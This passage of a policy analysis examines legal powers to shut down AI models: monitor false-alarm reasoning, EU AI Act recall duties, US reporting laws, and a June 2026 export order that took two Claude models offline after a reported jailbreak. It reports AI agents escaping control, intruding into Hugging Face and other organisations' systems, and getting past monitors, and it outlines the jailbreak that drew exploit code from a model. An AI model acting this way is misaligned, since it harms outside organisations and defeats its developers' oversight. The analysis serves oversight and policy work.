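The second alarm is also much weaker evidence if it depends on the first. Two monitors may read the same faulty log, or rely on copies of the same model to interpret it. If the second monitor repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, the probability after two alarms is about 47%. If it repeats half of them, the probability is only about 15%. If it merely copies the first monitor, the probability stays at 8.7%. Similar monitors may also both miss a loss of control, because an agent that has found a way past one may get past the other.

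Evidence from different organisations is more likely to be independent. In July, Hugging Face found intruders in its own systems, and OpenAI's separate monitoring later produced an alert. Either company could have misread its own records, but both were unlikely to make the same error.

The starting probability matters as much as the monitor. If the chance of lost control were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would raise it to about 91%. The hundredfold difference that OpenAI found between test conditions and ChatGPT's normal set-up concerned one kind of behaviour, so it cannot be converted directly into this probability. It is still a good reason to act sooner on an alarm from a model running without its usual safeguards.

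Since the incident, OpenAI has adopted a rule that partly reflects this reasoning. For the most severe alerts, its staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the system running. In the illustrative example, about nine in ten pauses after a single alarm would be unnecessary. A company can tolerate that for an internal experiment, but a hospital might not if each pause shut down its patient records.

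The AI Kill Switch Act does not specify how sure the Secretary has to be. An emergency order requires a determination that a covered incident "has occurred", which would be hard to justify at a probability of 8.7%. Under a separate part of the bill, the Secretary is to consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing a model down to shutting it off, for use when there is "credible risk" of an incident. A short pause after one alarm fits the "credible risk" wording better.

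### Whether to wait for harm

One way to limit false alarms is to act only after someone has been hurt. California took roughly this approach to reporting. According to a floor analysis from the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

There is a good case for such a condition. People outside the company can establish whether a death or injury occurred, and a developer can more easily tell when the law applies to it. Fewer hospitals and businesses would lose a service because of a faulty monitor. A trigger that depends on alarms could also penalise the companies that monitor most carefully, since they would detect more incidents. Stix and colleagues warn that treating minor events as loss of control could amount to "crying wolf" and make people more sceptical of a real emergency.

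But a harm condition would trigger a duty to stop a system too late. It would have allowed OpenAI's agents to keep running throughout July, because breaking into a company's servers does not injure anyone. Whether an out-of-control agent causes injury may depend on luck, such as whether it reaches a company that hosts datasets or one that runs ambulances. By the time anyone is hurt, the agent may have copied itself to places its developer cannot reach.

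The bodily injury condition in the state laws also produces odd results. If a warehouse robot's model escaped control and the robot bruised a worker, the incident would meet the condition. If an escaped model did $900 million of property damage without hurting anyone, the incident would not meet it, and the damage would also fall short of the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk.

US drug law lets the government declare an imminent hazard before anyone has been injured. AI law could similarly require a report and a pause whenever a system escapes its permitted environment or a stop command fails, and require evidence of serious harm, or of a high risk of it, only for a long suspension or a large penalty. US consumer law already sets a lower threshold for reporting than for ordering a recall.

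## Duties already in force for AI systems

As of December 2026, neither EU nor US law places a general duty on developers to switch off a model they can no longer control. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires companies to disable or recall certain AI systems and lets the European Commission ask a developer to remove a model from the market. But EU lawmakers have postponed the duties on companies, and the Commission's power over models has an effect only if the Commission uses it. In the United States, California requires developers to report some incidents and New York soon will, but neither state's reporting law lets officials order a shutdown.

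### Systems and models under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes an AI system, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, from the general-purpose model that may run inside it. National authorities enforce most of the rules on systems, while the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls this a "hybrid enforcement model".

In July 2026, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office supervision of some AI systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the office alone supervises a system if the same company or group makes both the system and its model. The office therefore supervises a developer's own chatbot, while a national authority supervises a bank's help desk built on that developer's model. National authorities also still supervise some systems whose provider made both the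 system and the model, such as AI for critical infrastructure. Unless the Commission acts against the model itself, stopping every product built on it could require decisions by many authorities.

The Act's definition of recall includes disabling a system that deployers already have. Withdrawal is narrower and, in the European Commission's text of Article 3, means preventing a system "in the supply chain" from being made available. If an authority ordered only the withdrawal of a hosted system, the company might argue that existing customers could stay connected. Ordering a recall as well would rule out that argument.

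### When companies must act without an order

Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system to correct or remove it if it appears to breach the Act. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers and importers, according to the European Commission.

The article does not mention loss of control. But the Act also requires high-risk systems to let a person interrupt them, so a failed stop command would probably be a breach. The provider would then have to act without waiting for an order. It could still repair the system instead of disabling it, because the article requires whichever measure is "appropriate". The article does not expressly require the provider to keep the system off during the repair.

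Deployers have a stricter duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*. A deployer must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay.

If a hospital's staff suspected that its AI triage tool ranked some very ill emergency patients too low, the hospital would have to stop using the tool even if nobody knew whether it breached the Act. The company that made the tool would not have to disable it until it had reason to suspect a breach, so the hospital would have to stop first despite knowing less about the system. Article 26 does not specify when the hospital may start using the tool again or how it should triage patients in the meantime.

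### Reports of serious incidents

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they occur. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity and engineers restored it the next day, the provider could argue that the disruption was not irreversible. A provider would not have to report an agent that ignored a stop command but caused none of these harms.

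The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu normally sets the deadline at 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for an infringement that harms people across several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

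The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. That regulation requires authorities to have a product withdrawn or recalled if it presents a serious risk and nothing else would effectively remove the risk. If the company and the authority both used all their time, the authority might act 22 days after the company learned of an ordinary serious incident, or nine days after it learned of one affecting infrastructure.

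The provider must also investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Switching off a hosted system need not destroy evidence, but retraining it could. A careful company would therefore stop the system, save a copy and the logs, and inform the authority before beginning repairs.

### Orders to remove a system

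Under Article 79, a national authority can order an operator to remove a risky system that breaches the Act, and must act itself if the operator does not. Its measures apply only in its own country at first. If neither another member state nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and authorities elsewhere must restrict the system too, according to the European Commission. The objection period is 30 days for practices that the Act prohibits.

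Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The authority can require the operator to remove the risk by a deadline the authority sets. This could be useful after a loss of control, because the authority would not have to identify a broken rule before acting.

The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system, order a company to keep its data, and have a system withdrawn or recalled. It must first notify the national authority whose market the decision affects. Companies normally have a right to be heard before such measures are taken, but EU market surveillance law lets an authority act before hearing them when health or safety makes the decision urgent. After a formal finding of non-compliance, the company must describe what it has done to comply. The amended Act does not specify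 a technical test for proving that a system is off.

A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these systems can ask the AI Office to intervene. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. It can also act on its own initiative, and in an emergency a phone call might be enough to prompt action.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The amendments postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These include the duties of providers and deployers in Articles 20 and 26 and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

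The rules on incident reports and national orders are in another chapter and have applied since 2 August 2026, but their practical effect is limited so far. Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and it is doubtful whether any system legally counts as high-risk before the classification rules apply. National orders are similarly limited, because a system cannot breach requirements that do not apply yet.

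According to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), the Article 79 procedure is meant for high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that present a risk and breach the Act's transparency rules. For now, authorities can enforce little beyond the prohibitions and the transparency rules. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that, since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have covered AI that produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. An agent does not break any of these rules merely by escaping its operator's control.

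| Provision | Who must act | Trigger | What they must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Reason to consider that it breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Postponed |
| Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Reason to consider that it may present a risk | Suspend use and inform others | Postponed |
| Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Report within 2, 10 or 15 days | Applies, but perhaps to nobody yet |
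| Article 79 | Operator, on an authority's order | Risk and a breach | Correct, withdraw or recall it | Applies, mainly to prohibited practices and transparency |
| Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Report without undue delay | Applies |
| Article 93 | Provider of a general-purpose model | Commission considers a request necessary and appropriate | Restrict, withdraw or recall it | Applies |

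Some older systems may stay outside the high-risk rules for much longer. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the rules will apply only if the tool's design later changes significantly. According to a recital in the amending regulation, selling a single unit before the deadline is enough, and the company can then keep selling identical units. In principle, it could sell the same tool in 2030 without a duty under Article 20 to disable it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Many AI products change too often to keep the exemption, but a company might dispute whether replacing the underlying model is a significant design change.

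### General-purpose models

The Act has no equivalent of Article 20 for general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. These providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act does not explicitly require them to take a model offline if nothing else would reduce the risk, though one could argue that the duty to mitigate implies this.

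Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its systemic risks are no longer acceptable. This is close to a duty to take a model out of service without waiting for a regulator's order, but signing is voluntary, and each company partly decides when the duty applies because it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signatories also accept deadlines for incident reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company.

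For other companies, removal depends on the Commission. Article 93 allows it to request three kinds of measure: steps to comply with the Act's basic duties for models, mitigation of a systemic risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall. The Commission can request mitigation only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. For withdrawal or recall, the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, it could allow the Commission to seek a recall without evaluating the model. That would help in an emergency, but a developer would surely object that the harshest measure should not require less evidence than mitigation.

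The Commission may first talk to the developer in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. The article sets no deadline for any of this.

*Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a company that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a "request" under Article 93. The fine can be up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission imposes the fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel it.

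Neither fines nor periodic penalties physically stop a model. A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' turnover, or €300 million for a company with €10 billion a year. A developer might prefer to pay that than lose its main product, though the Commission could presumably fine it again for continuing to refuse. For AI systems, the AI Office can also impose a periodic penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the same company, that is about €1.4 million a day, which would take 219 days to reach €300 million. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties when it explains how to set an amount, but the only sanction it lets the Commission impose on model providers is a fine.

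The Commission's power over models also depends on the model being on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used before release for research, development or prototyping. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has no power over an internal research model like the one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Withdrawing a model from the market would also not necessarily end its use in the developer's own tests.

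### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency.

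On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

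In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the incidents as the first enforcement test of the rules. The AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about agents that entered other organisations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. One request concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the other concerned an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to these incidents.

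By early December, the Commission had apparently not asked any company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Requests for information are a reasonable start, since officials need to know what happened before they can choose a remedy. But it was still collecting information months after the attack on Hugging Face, so its approach so far looks more like an ordinary investigation than an emergency response.

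### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer of frontier models, meaning the models trained with the most computing power, must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Under the statute, the report must give the incident's date, describe the incident and explain why it qualifies as critical. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

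New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, sets a shorter deadline. From 1 January 2027, developers will have to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

These deadlines depend on when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents on 20 July. If the incident had qualified under both laws and both had been in force, reports would have been due in New York by 23 July and in California by 4 August. But in late May, an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet. If the team's knowledge had counted as the company's and the behaviour had been serious enough to qualify, California's deadline would have fallen in mid-June, about a month before the attack.

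In California, the state's attorney general alone can seek a civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, against a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face this penalty. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small compared with the revenue the largest developers earn from a popular model.

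Journalists cannot obtain California's reports through public records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets even from the versions that legislators and the governor see, according to CalMatters (2025). The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services can share the reports with the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Office of Emergency Services' first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

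Neither law requires a developer to stop a model after an incident or lets the official who receives the report order the developer to do so. California's SB 53 could still create a take-down duty indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, and penalises them if they do not follow it. If a company promised in its framework to suspend any model that evaded monitoring, it could break the law by leaving such a model running. But the company chooses what to promise and can later weaken the promise, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law may therefore discourage companies from making precise promises.

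### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, and it has used that general power to make companies destroy AI models. An early case concerned Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. In its complaint, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they turned the feature on, when for most users it was on by default and could not be turned off. The FTC also alleged that the company kept photos from accounts users had deactivated, after promising to delete them, and that it used millions of facial images from users' photos to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses.

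The FTC finalised its settlement order with Everalbum in May 2021. The order required the company to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts and, within 90 days, to destroy the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The only proof of destruction required was the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. The order still specified a measure, a deadline and a form of proof, which is more than the AI Act does for general-purpose models.

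Everalbum had to delete its models because of how it had obtained the data, not because of anything the models did. The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, is closer to a loss of control. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system flagged innocent customers. The settlement banned the chain from using such technology for security for five years and required it to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid must also stop using any similar system it adopts afterwards if it cannot control the risks to consumers. The operator's inability to control a risk triggers this duty, but the duty binds only one company and covers only one kind of technology.

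The FTC could use the same general power against an AI developer that falsely claimed it could stop its agents. It would have to show deception or unfairness, and such cases usually take months or years. In the meantime, the FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction, which would be faster but would require evidence that the company is breaking the law or about to. Deleting a model destroys evidence about why it failed, so after a loss of control it would usually be better to order the company to stop the model and preserve it.

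### Consumer product law and software

US recall law covers software inside a physical product. In 2014, Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because a feature that let people silence the alarm by waving could stop it from sounding in a fire. Nest switched the feature off over the internet, and owners kept their alarms. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could presumably treat a robot or toy with a dangerous AI model the same way. The agency's power to recall a chatbot that consumers use through a browser is much less clear.

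Courts have gone somewhat further in lawsuits for compensation. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. In the EU, a new liability directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. These rules can make it expensive to leave a dangerous system running, but they do not give a safety regulator the power to switch it off.

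### Stop-service rules in China

Under China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider that finds illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, adjust the model to prevent a repeat, and report to the authorities. If it finds a user doing something illegal with the service, it must act, for example by warning the user, limiting functions, or suspending or ending the user's access. The authorities can also order a provider to suspend the service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the violation is serious. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. But the Measures focus on illegal content and illegal use, so an agent that ignored its operator without producing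 illegal content would not clearly trigger the duty to stop. They also cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, which excludes a model that a company only tested internally.

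## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

No federal law gives a US agency general power to switch off a dangerous AI model. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department caused two Claude models to go offline worldwide about a day after officials heard of a problem. It used export controls, which restrict what goods and technology can leave the country or reach foreigners.

### From release to shutdown

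Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

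On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The researchers had worded requests so that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

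Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, treats the 90 minutes as time to comply with the letter, but on the Axios timeline that deadline passed before any legal order existed.

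In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and applied until further notice. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

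Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to stop serving Americans. The restriction took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. LBC reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service to cut off "all users in all regions". Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

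### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

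| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Open to the public | Open to selected organisations |
| 26 June | Still under the original restrictions | No licence needed for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| From 1 July | Available worldwide, with a new classifier | Available to a set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

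The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, but only to users the government had approved by name. The public version returned with a new, stricter classifier, which by Anthropic's figures blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless coding requests more often. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic made promises as well as technical changes. According to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also committed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

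### The legal basis

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS usually sets controls in published rules, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

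Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first, set out in BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so an application from Anthropic was unlikely to succeed.

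Lutnick used this country-specific power against every foreign person, even a Canadian lawyer or a French nurse. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, several departments identify those technologies together, in a process that must include a public comment period. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed this process. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what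 evidence the department had and what Anthropic must do to have the controls lifted.

In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said "is informed" letters do not need the sign-offs that licences do. His answer does not settle whether other departments first had to identify the models as an emerging technology.

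### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export includes sending an item out of the United States. It also includes releasing technology or source code, the human-readable form of a program, to a foreign person inside the country. Such a release is called a deemed export and counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague, the company may have exported it to India under the regulation.

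The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that model weights fit these rules fairly well. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have affected the company's foreign employees while customers kept their access to the models. It might also have denied access to some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

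BIS had previously taken a narrow view of remote access. BIS (2009) advised that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, so a provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. In 2026, Anthropic shut down two models because it could not check its customers' nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export of the software, but added that it might involve an export of technology.

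That qualification gives the government an argument. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could count as controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not single out any kind of answer.

The government could also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of the original model's ability, access begins to look like a transfer of technology. The essay counters with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code.

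A bill in Congress also suggests that BIS lacks this power. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill was still pending in late July (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). Lawmakers sometimes legislate just to remove doubt, so BIS's own opinions are stronger evidence against the order.

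On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export law. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the restriction Legion had challenged.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. In his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Rozenshtein quotes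 him as saying the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. In its 12 June statement, the company wrote that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the results it had seen were a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that the government had presented its evidence only verbally. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June.

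By then Anthropic had also tested other models. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it named, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

This evidence comes from the company with the most to gain from it, but it has some outside support. Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She read it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, also agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its own technical case. On the public evidence, Anthropic's description of the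 jailbreak is more convincing than Sacks's.

It is harder to judge whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. Both accounts could be partly true if officials asked it to withdraw the model and it kept the model online because it considered the finding minor. The two sides also disagree about the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had known the release date and not objected, whereas Lawfare cites an official who said the administration had asked for a delay.

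### The order's five parts

The government issued the order because it feared misuse, not loss of control. Nobody alleged that the models had escaped or ignored a command, and Anthropic could turn both off within hours. The government also published no threshold for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify such an order. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of danger set by Mythos, but nobody has defined that level, so developers cannot test their own models against it.

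Lutnick made the decision, but it is unclear whose technical judgement he relied on. Kessler testified that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The order imposed a duty only on Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud service acted at Anthropic's request.

The legal power concerned military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreign national, and the shutdown cut off Americans too. Yet if Anthropic's comparisons are right, a foreign spy could have got the same help from another model that evening.

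Published accounts of the letter do not mention any requirement to prove that the models were off. Customers could see that the models had stopped responding, but not whether Anthropic's foreign employees still had access. Proof mattered more when the models returned. Anthropic reported how often its new classifier blocked the technique, and CAISI tested the safeguards, but Lutnick did not publish a standard they had to meet. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado calls the outcome a negotiated settlement conducted through private letters. Other developers could not learn from it how to get their own models back online.

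### Effects on users

Maldonado cites British lawmakers who noted that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Legion said in its complaint that the model was integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

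These reports show that the order caused disruption, but not how much. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and those that did could fall back on Anthropic's older models. The same order against a model that hospitals had used for a year could do far more damage. The June order also affected how buyers see American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Maldonado expects careful customers to spread their work across several suppliers, which would cost money but give them a fallback.

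### Urgency and fairness

Critics object that Anthropic received no written evidence, no hearing and no defined period to repair the safeguards. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants it to do so through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Maldonado proposes that officials disclose a jailbreak to the developer confidentially, give it a fixed time to patch the flaw, and escalate only if that fails. She also wants officials to show, before restricting an American model, that no open-weight or foreign model already offers the same capability.

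The administration's defenders answer that the danger was urgent and that Anthropic could have acted first. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If a jailbreak did give the public an unusually powerful hacking tool, waiting weeks for a hearing could be disastrous.

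Urgency can justify stopping a model before a hearing, but it does not explain the lack of a prompt hearing afterwards. A medical device company can have one within 10 days of an FDA order. Anthropic got meetings, but no formal chance to contest the evidence before an independent official. The bills that followed differ in how far they would provide that chance.

Commerce could also have issued a narrower order requiring Anthropic to block the reported technique and, until it had done so, to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model. Such limits depend on working filters, and the government's complaint was that Fable's had failed. But officials could have tested the temporary restriction and extended the order if it failed.

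### Export controls as a shutdown power

The order that took the Claude models offline also gave the government leverage over other developers. Under an executive order of 2 June, companies can voluntarily let officials examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers do not take part. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

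The same tool would work poorly after a loss of control, because it depends on who receives a technology, not on whether anyone can stop it. An American company with an agent that ignored shutdown commands could cut off its foreign customers and staff, keep the agent running for Americans, and still comply with a licence requirement like the one imposed on Anthropic. A developer testing a runaway model on its own American servers, with only American staff, might not export anything. If an agent copied its weights to a server in Singapore, that would fit the definition of an export much better, but requiring a licence would not bring the copy back.

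## Proposed powers to order an emergency shutdown

The Commerce Department used an export law to take two Claude models offline in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein's criticism of the episode is that the government has enormous power over the most capable models but no coherent legal framework for when or by what standard to use it.

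On 23 July, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would create such a framework. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act after an incident, while the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would let the Secretary of Commerce act before one. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the U.S. House text, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

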